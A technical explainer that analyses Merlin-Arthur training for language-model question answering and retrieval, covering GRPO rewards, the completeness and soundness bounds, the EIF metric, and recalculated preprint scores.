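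The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model to solve mathematics problems. Arthur answers the same question with the same context several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, so the answers differ. Each answer i then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

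Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, whereas an older method needed an additional model, often as large as the one being trained, to predict the reward. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

Suppose Arthur answers the Morgana version of the contract eight times. It abstains twice, writes "in time" three times and writes "no, too late" three times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and every other answer has −0.58. Training therefore penalizes "no, too late" as much as "in time", whereas the supervised loss would have made "no, too late" more likely.

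The reward doesn't require a human judge or a separate model trained on human preferences. The version of the passage determines what Arthur should do, and the question set supplies the correct answer when Arthur should give one. Other researchers apply similar rewards to fixed pairs of answerable and unanswerable contexts.

This variant brings back the risk that led the team to accept both answers in the supervised loss. If a Morgana version still contains the deadline, GRPO rewards Arthur for abstaining when it could have answered. The damage depends on how often Morgana fails to remove the evidence. The article's Morgana should fail less often late in training than the preprint's.

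GRPO also has trouble getting started if Arthur almost never abstains. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and Arthur learns nothing from that group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how useful the estimate is depends on the group's size and the variety of its rewards, and that the formula needs a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

If Arthur abstains 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight will contain no abstention. With groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the share is still 27%. The supervised loss avoids this problem because it raises the probability of "Reject" whether or not Arthur would have written it. The prompt's instruction to abstain probably helps GRPO, since it makes some abstentions likely from the start.

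### What the weights do to caution

Parcalabescu describes the weights as a way to set how cautious Arthur is. A larger weight for Morgana penalizes answers without evidence more heavily, so soundness rises, but Arthur may also abstain on questions it could have answered. Shifting weight to the original and Merlin versions makes Arthur answer more questions but occasionally make confident mistakes.

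The simple scoring scheme gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose there are no original contexts and Arthur cannot tell who prepared a text. Let R be how many times more likely the text is as a Merlin version than as a Morgana version. Answering gives the better expected score when Merlin's weight times R is greater than Morgana's weight. Under the January weights, R must exceed 0.5, so Arthur should answer even if the text is somewhat more typical of Morgana. Under the equal December weights, R must exceed 1.

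Wäldchen and colleagues went the other way. Their masked-image loss gives Morgana a weight γ and Merlin 1 − γ, and they set γ above 0.5 where they wanted good soundness. At γ = 0.67, a value from one of their experiments, Arthur should answer only if R is greater than about 2. The January weights correspond to a γ of one third. (The 2024 method trains on the original images in separate passes, so they have no weight in this loss.)

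That experiment shows some of what can go wrong when Morgana has no weight. The team used census records to train a classifier that accepted only men. Merlin could reveal one item from each record, with a penalty for revealing the person's sex. At γ = 0, Merlin revealed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could classify people accurately by which item it received, whatever the item contained. At γ = 0.67, this code no longer worked. Merlin revealed the person's sex despite the penalty, and when the penalty was larger, Arthur's accuracy was 0.45, close to chance.

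A similar code could form in text. If Merlin tended to keep the last sentence of a clause whenever the answer was "no", Arthur could learn to infer the answer from the position of the remaining text. The text version of Merlin has no parameters to train, so it cannot itself learn a code, but its selections follow Arthur's probabilities and would reinforce any such habit. Training needs to put some weight on Morgana to penalize the habit.

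The original version's weight is harder to interpret. Including this version keeps training close to actual use, because users give Arthur unmasked contexts. It always trains Arthur to answer on HotpotQA, but on SQuAD2.0 it also trains Arthur to abstain, because many of the original questions are unanswerable. The same weights can therefore make Arthur more cautious on one question set than on another.

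Parcalabescu says that the choice should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one, and that the method can't determine this. In the contract example, a buyer who wrongly believes the notice is in time may lose a claim, whereas a buyer who gets no answer spends a few minutes reading the full document. That would justify giving Morgana a weight of more than a quarter. But doubling her weight might not halve the wrong answers, so a developer would still have to try several settings and measure the results.

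### Why the versions have to keep up with Arthur

Parcalabescu objects to making the Merlin and Morgana versions once, before training, and reusing them, because a fixed dataset covers only the mistakes the model was making when it was created. Reusing them would take less compute than making new versions during training.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both. Merlin might show Arthur only the sea from pictures of boats and only the sky from pictures of islands. Arthur would learn to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, and would always be right on Merlin's selections. But if Morgana then showed the sky from a picture of a boat, Arthur would answer "island".

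Arthur's best response is to abstain when it sees only sea or sky. But its input doesn't show who made the selection, so it also abstains on Merlin's selections, and completeness falls. Completeness recovers only when Merlin starts showing the boat instead. If the selections were fixed, Merlin would keep showing the sea, and Arthur would keep getting conflicting training signals from the same kind of image.

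In the contract example, Arthur might at first answer "in time" because the buyer met the rule about written notice. Once training has discouraged that, Arthur might start comparing the 15 days with the 30-day period for invoices. A new Morgana version would keep the invoice sentence if it now misled Arthur. An old version might have hidden that sentence, in which case training on the old version would never correct the new mistake.

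Related evidence comes from *DeepSeekMath*, which fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own correct answers. One run used only answers from the initial model, and another used fresh answers from the model as it changed. The results were similar early in training, but fresh answers were clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point. The experiment refreshed the answers but not the contexts, so it supports Parcalabescu's argument only by analogy. A closer test would train one Arthur on fixed versions and another on fresh ones, with the same questions and number of steps.

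Making the versions from Arthur's own probabilities also means that a question counts as unanswerable when Morgana has removed whatever Arthur was depending on, rather than when an annotator judges that the passage lacks the answer. This directs training at Arthur's actual weaknesses and needs no annotated unanswerable questions, but the masks are poor early in training.

The versions can be slightly out of date. In the December setup, each GPU made versions for eight questions and then trained on two questions at a time, so Arthur was updated four times before the next round of masking. The last two questions therefore used versions made three updates earlier. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues chose this delay to keep the masks from following every fluctuation in Arthur's parameters. Parcalabescu's article describes versions made anew at every step, but a lag of three updates is small in a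 run of 200.

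## What completeness and soundness prove about use of the evidence

High completeness means that Arthur usually answers correctly from the text Merlin keeps, but that text may not support the answer. With the code of sea and sky, Arthur was always right on Merlin's selections, although a patch of sea is not evidence of a boat, so measuring accuracy on those selections cannot detect such a code.

Wäldchen and colleagues credit *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) with identifying this kind of collusion. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) added an adversary that can exploit such a code, as Morgana does. It also proved that selectors do best by choosing features that carry a lot of information about the class. But the proof assumes that features are independent and that a selector picks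 only one at a time, without regard to what surrounds it. Neither assumption holds for sentences in a document. The proof also doesn't quantify what happens when players make mistakes, as all trained models do.

### The bound on precision

Wäldchen and colleagues give such a figure in their Theorem 2.11, which applies when each input belongs to exactly one of two classes. An example is a large collection of cases like the contract one, where the correct answer is "in time" for half of the cases and "too late" for the other half. A feature is any part of a case that Merlin or Morgana can show to Arthur.

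Suppose Merlin shows a feature from one case. Its precision is the share of all cases containing that feature that have the same correct answer. The rule about written notice appears about equally often in both groups, so its precision is about 0.5. The ten-day deadline, together with a question that mentions 15 days, appears only in cases where the notice is late, so its precision is 1. The theorem gives a lower bound on Pr(M), the average precision of what Merlin shows:

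Pr(M) ≥ 1 − εc − (κ/α)εs / [1 − εc + (κ/α)εs/B]

- εc is the completeness error, the share of Merlin versions on which Arthur fails to give the correct class. The theorem uses the class with the higher error.
- εs is the soundness error, the share of Morgana versions on which Arthur gives the wrong class, again for the worse class. Abstentions do not count as errors.
- B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. It is 1 when they are equal.
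- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large when some features crowd into a few inputs of one class but are spread thinly over the other, and it is never below 1.
- α is the relative success rate. It compares how often Morgana fools Arthur, where one of Merlin's persuasive features is available, with how often Merlin succeeds.

When κ, α and B all equal 1, the bound becomes 1 − εc − εs/(1 − εc + εs). Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues use this version for text.

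A rough argument explains the precision guarantee. Suppose both error rates are 10% and there are 100 in-time cases and 100 late ones. Merlin finds text that persuades Arthur to answer "in time" in 90 of the in-time cases. Morgana would find any such text in the late cases too, but she makes Arthur wrongly answer "in time" in at most 10 of them. So at most 10 of every 100 cases that contain persuasive text are late. We subtract another 10 percentage points for the cases where Merlin fails, because the text shown there might have no precision, which leaves a guaranteed precision of 0.80.

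In the boats and islands example, the code of sea and sky has completeness of 100% and soundness of zero. The bound on precision is therefore 1 − 0 − 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, which exactly matches the actual precision of a patch of sea.

### From precision to bits

Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues derive a lower bound on its average from the precision:

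Information ≥ H(class) − H_b(Pr(M)), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the feature, which is one bit for two equally common classes. H_b is the most uncertainty that can remain, on average, after seeing it. H_b is zero at a precision of 1 and one bit at 0.5. At 0.80 it is 0.72 bits, so completeness and soundness errors of 10% each guarantee that the feature gives at least 0.28 bits of information about the class. A precision bound of 0.5 or lower guarantees no information.

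| Completeness | Soundness | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 99% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.07 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |

Completeness of 99% proves very little if Arthur answers wrongly on half of the Morgana versions. Even when completeness and soundness are both 99%, a seventh of the bit remains uncertain.

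The balance of the classes matters more than the bound on precision suggests. If 80% of the cases were late, errors of 10% each would still guarantee a precision of 0.79. But the guaranteed information would be zero, because always answering "too late" without seeing any text would be right in 80% of the cases. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues assume balanced classes and argue that a tester can arrange this when sampling the evaluation set.

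All of these figures are averages over a set of inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues also derive a much weaker statement about single selections. If the average precision is at least 0.80, at least half of Merlin's selections have a precision of 0.60 or more. Parcalabescu writes that a score of this kind "applies to a single answer after the fact", but the theorem does not support that claim.

The bound also concerns the text that Merlin keeps, but a user gives Arthur the full context. It limits how uninformative Merlin's text can be and does not show how Arthur arrived at a particular answer.

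### Tests on census records and handwritten digits

The 2024 experiments were small enough to check the theory against the results. In the census experiment, Merlin could no longer signal a person's sex through education and working hours once training gave weight to Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues had first removed the relationship and marital status columns because they correlate strongly with sex. When the researchers left these columns in, Merlin could use them as substitutes.

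Morgana can't expose a correlation like that, because it exists in the original data, not just in Merlin's choices. If one supplier's customers always gave notice late, the supplier's name would have a precision of 1 without settling any dispute. A high information score therefore does not mean the selected text is the right kind of evidence.

Precision usually can't be measured directly, because a feature large enough to be informative rarely occurs twice in a dataset. Handwritten digits are an exception. The team restricted the MNIST collection to two digits at a time (2 and 4, or 6 and 9) and looked for other images with the same pixels that Merlin had selected. One piece of a 4, for example, occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s.

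The theoretical bound was always below the measured precision. It was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels but much too low when he could show few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. The team took this as evidence that κ and α were not a problem and called for tests on other datasets. The result is decent evidence for pairs of digits but not much evidence for documents, where κ and α depend on different patterns and procedures.

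### Allowing for a weak model

A low guarantee can mean that Arthur ignores the evidence, but it can also mean that Arthur is a weak model that gets many questions wrong with the complete context. To separate the two, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues introduce the Explained Information Fraction (EIF), which divides the guaranteed information by an estimate of all the information in Arthur's answers:

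EIF = [1 − H_b(Pr(M))] / [1 − H_b(C)]

C is Arthur's accuracy on the original contexts. If C is 90%, the denominator is 0.53 bits, so a guarantee of 0.28 bits gives an EIF of 0.52. The formula assumes two equally common classes and equal error rates in both.

Parcalabescu explains that this ratio is flawed because its denominator shrinks as the model gets worse, so the same guarantee looks better on a worse model. The 0.28 bits would give an EIF of 1 at 80% accuracy and 1.47 at 75%, although EIF is meant to be a share, which cannot be more than 1.

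The denominator is also the same for accuracies of 27% and 73%. This makes sense with two classes, because a reader could reverse the answers of a model that is usually wrong. But knowing that an answer to an open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" is wrong doesn't give the reader the right one.

The team's main results therefore use conditional evaluation, which leaves out the questions that Arthur gets wrong with the original context. Accuracy on the remaining questions is 100% by construction, so the denominator is one bit and the conditional EIF is 1 − H_b(Pr(M)).

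Conditioning on the questions Arthur answers correctly with the full file is a reasonable way to test whether those answers depend on evidence, but it leaves out the answers Arthur invents, which a user would most want to know about. Suppose Arthur answers 60 of 100 contract questions correctly with the full file and invents an answer to the other 40. Of the 60, it answers 54 correctly on Merlin versions and six wrongly on Morgana versions. The conditional errors are both 10%, so the conditional EIF is 0.28, and it would be the same if Arthur had answered the other 40 correctly.

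The filter also makes conditional scores harder to compare. Llama-3.2-1B answered 27% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before training and 57% after Merlin-Arthur training, so its two conditional scores come from different sets of questions. The later set is likely to contain harder questions, which could lower the score even if Arthur's use of evidence had improved. Questions that Arthur can answer from memory pass the filter whatever the context contains, so they are probably overrepresented in both sets.

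### Features that crowd into a few documents

Using the simplified bound for text means assuming that κ is about 1. Wäldchen and colleagues use 14 imaginary pictures to show what can go wrong. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six pieces of fruit. The second has six pictures with one piece of fruit each and one picture with all six fish.

Each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.50 and it carries no information about the class. Merlin can still show a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, and Arthur can answer accordingly. The scheme fails only on the two crowded pictures. In the picture with six pieces of fruit, Merlin has only fruit to show, and Morgana can use the same picture to fool Arthur. Both error rates are one in seven.

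If we assume κ is 1, the bound is 1 − 1/7 − 1/7 = 0.71, well above the true precision of 0.50. This bound certifies 0.14 bits of information when there is none. The error is much larger with 100 fish and 100 pieces of fruit, where both error rates are about 1% and the same calculation certifies 0.86 bits.

The correct κ for the 14 pictures is 6. Its definition starts from a set of features F, a feature z in that set and a class l:

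κ_l(z, F) = P(z present | other class, some feature of F present) / P(z present | class l, some feature of F present)

Let F be the six fish and l the class with one fish per picture. Only one picture in the other class contains any fish, and it contains all six, so the numerator is 1. In class l, each fish appears in one of the six pictures with fish, so the denominator is 1/6. The ratio is 6. To compute κ in general, we take the highest such ratio in each input of the class that contains a feature from F, average these ratios over the inputs, and choose the F and l that give the largest average. With κ = 6, the bound falls to 0.36, which is below the true precision.

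Something similar could happen with contracts. Suppose each short contract in the "in time" group contains one of six harmless standard clauses, while one long master agreement in the "too late" group contains all six. Merlin could use any of these clauses to signal "in time", and Morgana could exploit the code only with the master agreement. Collections that mix short documents with very long ones seem prone to this pattern.

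Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues justify κ ≈ 1 by citing the 2024 paper, which assumes only that κ and α are O(1), meaning they stay within some constant limit. That limit could be 6, and at 10% and 10% the guarantee disappears when κ/α reaches 6.

They also expect strongly uneven features only in badly formed data, such as data with many conflicting expressions, which someone could filter out beforehand. They add that thousands of random samples and adversarial training make the problem negligible. But κ is a property of the distribution from which the samples come, so more samples don't reduce it. Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove the problem either, because the fish-and-fruit code gives Morgana very few inputs to exploit.

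κ is proven to be at most the largest number of features that any one input contains, but this limit does not help much here. If Merlin keeps two of five sentences, there are ten possible selections, so the limit is 10. That is already too high to guarantee anything when the completeness and soundness errors are 10% each. With forty sentences and 24 hidden, the limit is about 63 billion.

The true κ may be far lower. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even when a dataset contains a bad set of features, it would be hard for Merlin to find. A Merlin that ranks sentences one at a time, with no trained parameters, does seem unlikely to construct an elaborate code. This is a good reason to suspect that κ is often small in practice, but Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm a low κ for a given dataset.

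### A Morgana that misses wrong answers

The relative success rate α deals with a different problem. Low soundness error could mean that Arthur is hard to fool, or that Morgana is bad at fooling it. For each class l, the theorem considers the features that Merlin uses to convince Arthur of l and takes the ratio

P(Morgana convinces Arthur of l | other class, such a feature present) / P(Merlin convinces Arthur of l | class l, such a feature present)

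α is the smaller of the two ratios. Morgana does not have to find every possible way to fool Arthur, only to exploit Merlin's persuasive features about as successfully as Merlin does.

Suppose Morgana succeeds half as often as Merlin, so α is 0.5. With completeness and soundness errors of 10% each, the bound on precision becomes 0.9 − 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.72, and the guarantee falls from 0.28 bits to 0.14. Replacing Morgana with one twice as successful would also give 0.14 bits, because the soundness error would rise to 20% and α would rise to 1.

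The wrong answers that a weak Morgana misses lower the soundness error and so raise the calculated guarantee. Only the general theorem corrects for this, by including α, which the EIF formula omits. Reporting 0.28 bits when the assumptions justify only 0.14 is therefore optimistic, whereas Parcalabescu says that a weak Morgana "does not make the number wrong, only pessimistic".

A weak Merlin can make the bound too low. This happened in the digit experiments when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana was an optimiser that could work directly on the test images. Wäldchen and colleagues attributed the low bound to Merlin's disadvantage. They got the tightest bounds when both used the same kind of procedure.

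Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues likewise give Merlin and Morgana the same single-deletion method, which is the best argument for an α near 1. However, Morgana's ranking can become close to random late in training, while Merlin's stays informative because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. α could therefore fall during training, and soundness could rise partly because the test gets easier.

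A tester could remove much of this uncertainty by using a stronger Morgana for evaluation than for training. Wäldchen and colleagues propose that auditors bring their own Morgana, and note that exhaustive search is feasible for small inputs. For example, choosing up to half of the 14 columns in a census record allows at most 3,432 selections of any one size. An exhaustive search on short passages would show how many wrong answers the usual Morgana misses. Doing this throughout training would take a lot of computation, but a tester only has to do it once for each finished model.

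### Whether the answers form two classes

The theorem covers two classes of inputs. A generator can write any text, so Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues treat the reference answer as one class and all other answers as the second. They say this preserves the guarantees on completeness and soundness.

The theorem needs two classes of inputs, but "the reference answer" and "anything else" are classes of outputs. In the theorem, a boat picture and an island picture are different inputs with different labels, and Morgana tries to make Arthur assign a boat picture to the island class. If the two classes are "the reference answer" and "anything else", every input has the same label, because the right response to every question is its reference answer. The second class then has no inputs to use in the definitions of precision, κ and α.

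The one-bit budget has the same problem. Parcalabescu compares the two outcomes, correct and incorrect, to a fair coin, which has one bit of entropy. But conditional evaluation keeps only the questions that Arthur gets right, so the outcome on the original context is known in advance and has zero entropy. Sampling cannot balance the classes either, because there are no incorrect answers to sample.

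This is easy to solve for some tasks. The contract question has two answers, "in time" and "too late", and a tester can collect equal numbers of each. The theorem then applies as long as the tester measures the errors separately for the two groups and uses the worse ones. An open question could also become a two-class task if the tester attached proposed answers to the contexts, half of them correct, and asked Arthur whether each context supported its answer. But that would test how well Arthur judges proposed answers, whereas in the team's experiments it wrote its own.

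Wäldchen and colleagues limited their proof to two classes and left the extension to further work, although their training method handles more than two. Extending the proof to open-ended answers therefore requires an argument that neither paper provides. Completeness and soundness are still meaningful as measured rates, since they record what Arthur did on two kinds of altered context. But for open-ended questions, there is so far no basis for converting those rates into guaranteed bits.

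### The question stays visible

In the image experiments, Arthur classified a masked picture, but in the text game it always sees the complete question, which may be enough for it to answer from parametric knowledge.

An Arthur that has memorised the answers to the whole question set and ignores every context would answer all Merlin versions correctly, so completeness would be 100%. It would also answer all Morgana versions correctly, which the preprint counts as sound. The conditional EIF would be 1, the highest possible score, although the context contributed nothing. This does not contradict the theorem. If the question is part of what Merlin shows, then Merlin's selection does determine the answer, but the information comes from the question and not from the document.

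Strict soundness deals with this case. The memorising Arthur never abstains, so its strict soundness is zero, which makes its EIF zero too. Strict soundness never exceeds ordinary soundness, so using it in the formula can lower the guarantee but never raise it. Parcalabescu improves on the preprint here, and strict soundness is the better basis for a claim about where answers come from.

Arthur could get perfect completeness and soundness scores by using the context only to decide whether to answer, then taking the answer itself from memory. It would abstain when the deadline was missing and answer "too late" when any deadline was visible, even one of 20 days. Hiding text cannot expose this, because detecting it requires changing what the evidence says. The scores also don't measure whether the source text is true.

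### Printed scores that do not follow from the formula

The January 2026 preprint reports conditional completeness, conditional soundness and conditional EIF, so a reader can recalculate the last from the other two. For Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, completeness is 99% and soundness is 91% after both standard fine-tuning and Merlin-Arthur training. The formula therefore gives an EIF of 0.55 for both, but the preprint reports 0.03 for standard fine-tuning and 0.29 for Merlin-Arthur training.

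The table repeats the calculation for all nine combinations of model and question set.

| Question set | Model | Standard, printed | Standard, recalculated | Merlin-Arthur, printed | Merlin-Arthur, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Llama 3B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Qwen 4B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 1B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
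| HotpotQA | Llama 3B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 4B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 4B | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

On HotpotQA, the advantage of Merlin-Arthur training is large by both the preprint's figures and the formula. With the formula, the advantage remains on SQuAD2.0, but on TriviaQA it disappears for the two Llama models and reverses for Qwen. The two sets of figures differ even more for the models before fine-tuning. The preprint reports a conditional EIF of zero in all nine cases, but the formula gives 0.35 to 0.51 on SQuAD2.0 and 0.12 to 0.68 on TriviaQA.

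Rounding cannot explain the gap between the printed and recalculated EIF scores. For Llama 1B on TriviaQA, any completeness and soundness values that round to 99% and 91% give an EIF between 0.52 and 0.58. With completeness at 99%, the printed scores would require soundness of about 37% after standard fine-tuning and 78% after Merlin-Arthur training. Averaging the EIF over batches cannot explain the gap either, because it would tend to raise the EIF above the recalculated value.

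The team may have printed average error rates but calculated the EIF from the worse of two groups, as the theorem requires. If the groups were answerable and unanswerable questions, the gap should be small on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions, and larger on the other two sets, and this is roughly the pattern. The EIF may also have already used strict soundness, which would lower the scores of models that answer trivia from memory. Neither explanation accounts for the entries where the printed figure is higher than the recalculated one, such as 0.39 against 0.29 on SQuAD2.0.

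The preprint's discussion of these results doesn't mention the mismatch. Parcalabescu's later article, which uses the stricter definition of soundness and additional models, reports scores of 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six settings but doesn't explain the earlier figures. It says the new scores mean that more than half of what the model does provably comes from the context. By the formula, a score of 0.55 corresponds to a guaranteed precision of about 0.91, so even if every assumption held, the "half" would be a share of one bit, not of the answers or their content.

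## How completeness and soundness select passages for training the retriever

The problem in the contract example began when the retriever missed the ten-day clause. Parcalabescu argues that a better retriever would not make Arthur's training unnecessary, because someone still has to judge whether the retrieved text is complete. The text can be incomplete even when the search has missed nothing. In one German case file, a developer promises to apply for an exemption if the project turns out to need one, and no retriever can fetch a decision that nobody has made yet.

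Arthur learns to make this judgement, which Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues also use to train the retriever. They freeze a fully trained Arthur, have it try to answer from masked versions of each document, and use the results to decide which versions the retriever should learn to rank high or low.

### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training gives the retriever a question and a pool of documents, each labelled positive (worth retrieving) or negative. It adjusts the encoder to bring the question's vector closer to the positives' vectors than to the negatives'.

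Negatives can be easy or hard. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) uses up to five hard negatives per question, which resemble the question but are not part of the evidence, and five simple ones drawn at random. The loss shows why hard negatives matter:

L = −ln [Σ exp(f(q, d⁺)) / Σ exp(f(q, d))], where f(q, d) = sim(q, d)/τ

The numerator sums over the positives d⁺, and the denominator sums over every document d in the pool. Sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the positives' share of the total, and the loss is zero when that share is 1.

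Suppose the full contract has a similarity of .80 to the question, a copy without the deadline has .75, and a soup recipe has .20. With τ = 0.05, the contract's share is .73 and the loss is 0.31. If the pool held only the contract and the recipe, the loss would be 0.000006, and the retriever would learn almost nothing. Training pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share, so it pushes the incomplete copy down about 60,000 times as strongly as the recipe.

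With several positives, this loss tends to be winner-take-all, like the 2024 loss for images, because it depends only on the positives' total share. If a Merlin version had a similarity of .70 and the original had .80, the loss would push up the Merlin version's score only about a seventh as strongly as the original's.

### How Arthur's answers become labels

Developers usually take hard negatives from search results. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), for example, draws them from the top 100 passages that a frozen encoder retrieves for a question, except those marked as evidence. *RaDeR* (2025), which trains retrievers to find mathematical theorems, uses retrieved theorems that a language model does not mark as relevant. Merlin-Arthur selection also relies on a model, but it tests whether the model can answer from a text instead of having it judge the text's relevance.

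Completeness and soundness are rates over many questions. For a single version, each is either 1 or 0, and the procedure uses these values as follows.

1. Make two Merlin versions of the correct document, with 30% and 60% of the units hidden, and two Morgana versions, with 60% and 80% hidden.
2. Ask Arthur the question with the 60% Merlin version. If it answers correctly, add both Merlin versions to the positives, next to the original document.
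3. Ask Arthur the question with the 60% Morgana version. If it answers wrongly or abstains, replace two of the ordinary negatives with the two Morgana versions. If it answers correctly, leave both out, because the evidence may have survived.

In the five-sentence contract example, the 60% versions are the same as before, with the ten-day deadline visible in Merlin's and hidden in Morgana's. Merlin's 30% version hides only the invoice rule, because the algorithm rounds 1.5 sentences down to one, and Morgana's 80% version keeps only that rule. The question has five possible outcomes, two for Merlin and three for Morgana.

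| Tested version | Arthur's response | What happens to both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin, 60% hidden | "No, too late" | They become positives |
| Merlin, 60% hidden | "In time", or abstention | The retriever does not see them |
| Morgana, 60% hidden | "In time" | They become negatives |
| Morgana, 60% hidden | Abstention | They become negatives |
| Morgana, 60% hidden | "No, too late" | The retriever does not see them |

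The check in the last row matters because this stage uses a fully trained Arthur, and by then Morgana's masks are nearly random and can leave the evidence visible. Without the check, the retriever would learn to rank such versions low even though they answer the question. The check makes Morgana's late masks usable but leaves fewer of them.

The labels are accurate only to the extent that Arthur relies on the text. If Arthur remembers the answer, a Merlin version without the evidence becomes a positive, and a Morgana version without it drops out. Correctly guessing "no" to the contract question has the same effects. If Arthur misreads a Morgana version that still contains the deadline, a good document becomes a negative. These errors are a reason to train the generator first and to expect cleaner labels on private documents than on trivia.

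The rule also works only for questions that have an answer. The correct response to an unanswerable SQuAD2.0 question is "Reject", so if the generator abstained on the Merlin version, the rule would label a paragraph without the answer as a positive.

### Testing two versions out of four

Arthur receives only the most heavily masked Merlin version and the least masked Morgana version, and its response to each also decides the label of the other version from the same procedure. This shortcut assumes that the correct answer only becomes less likely as either procedure hides more. If Arthur answers correctly with 60% hidden by Merlin, it should also answer correctly with 30% hidden. If it fails with 60% hidden by Morgana, it should also fail with 80% hidden.

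Generators do not always satisfy this assumption. Before Merlin-Arthur training, the correct answer became more likely when Merlin's moderate masking removed distracting text, and again when almost all the text was masked. After training, the second rise disappeared from the SQuAD curves in the December version of the preprint. The assumption is therefore more plausible for a trained Arthur than for an untrained one, but still not guaranteed.

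The shortcut is fairly safe for Merlin even when the assumption fails. Both of his versions come from the same ranking, so the 30% version contains everything in the 60% version. If that includes the deadline, the positive label is right even if the 30% version's additional clauses would have confused Arthur.

Morgana's case is riskier. Suppose her 60% version keeps the deadline and the 30-day invoice period, and Arthur wrongly compares the 15 days with the 30. Her 80% version might then also hide the invoice period, leaving only the deadline. Arthur could answer correctly from that sentence, but the retriever would get it as a negative.

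The shortcut saves little computation. Ranking the sentences of a forty-sentence document already takes forty runs of Arthur, and testing all four versions would add only two more short answers, so a developer who cared about label quality could easily test them all.

### A condition that cannot occur

The pseudocode in the January revision contradicts the procedure above. It adds Morgana versions to the pool only when Arthur both abstains and is not sound. But abstaining counts as sound, so the condition is never true. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would add none, and the new retriever would differ from the baseline only in its additional positives.

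The prose and the caption of a plot comparing several retriever settings use "or" where the pseudocode uses "and". With "or", the rule requires only that Arthur fail to give the correct answer. One of the plotted settings uses Morgana versions without Merlin versions, which would be pointless if no Morgana version could enter the pool.

The December pseudocode has a different oddity. It counts any response except the correct answer as "sound", and it checks for abstention on the Merlin version instead of the Morgana version. It therefore admits Morgana versions when Arthur misses the correct answer on them, unless Arthur abstained on the Merlin version. This is close to what the prose describes, so the January condition is probably a slip made in rewriting the pseudocode. The code could confirm this. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues promise to release it before publication, but Parcalabescu's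 later article, which deals only with the generator, does not mention it.

### What else is in the pool

In the January setup, each question comes with one correct document and 13 negatives, so a batch of 256 questions contains 3,584 documents. Morgana versions replace at most two of the 13 negatives. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) uses a similar proportion, with three negatives generated by a language model for every 15 found by search.

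Some of the ordinary negatives are artificial confounders. To make one, the team copies the correct document and either removes the answer sentence, replaces it with a random sentence from another document, or replaces each of its characters with a random symbol. These copies are very hard negatives because, before training, the retriever gave them similarity scores close to the correct document's and higher than those of real paragraphs from the same source.

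The December version lists the negatives it used in training for each question set, before any Morgana versions replaced some of them.

| Question set | Ordinary documents | Answer sentence replaced | Answer sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 supplied with the question | 2 | 1 |
| SQuAD | 10 from the same source as the correct paragraph | 3 | 1 |
| TriviaQA | 8 chosen at random | None | None |

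Making a confounder requires an annotation that shows where the answer is, and TriviaQA has none. Morgana is more practical here because it needs only the reference answer.

It also makes the TriviaQA comparison less informative. The baseline retriever there trained only on random documents, so almost any hard negative might have helped it. A fairer baseline would use hard negatives from ordinary search results. The SQuAD and HotpotQA comparisons are fairer, since both retrievers trained on documents that lacked only the answer sentence. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* uses the same rule and the same frozen model to choose negatives in both of the training methods it compares, because a gain could otherwise come from harder negatives.

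### How much the retriever improved

The main measure is Recall@1, the share of questions for which the retriever ranks the correct document first. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues report that it was 2 to 11 percentage points above the baseline, depending on the question set. They also report a better mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of 1 divided by the correct document's rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three questions give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58.

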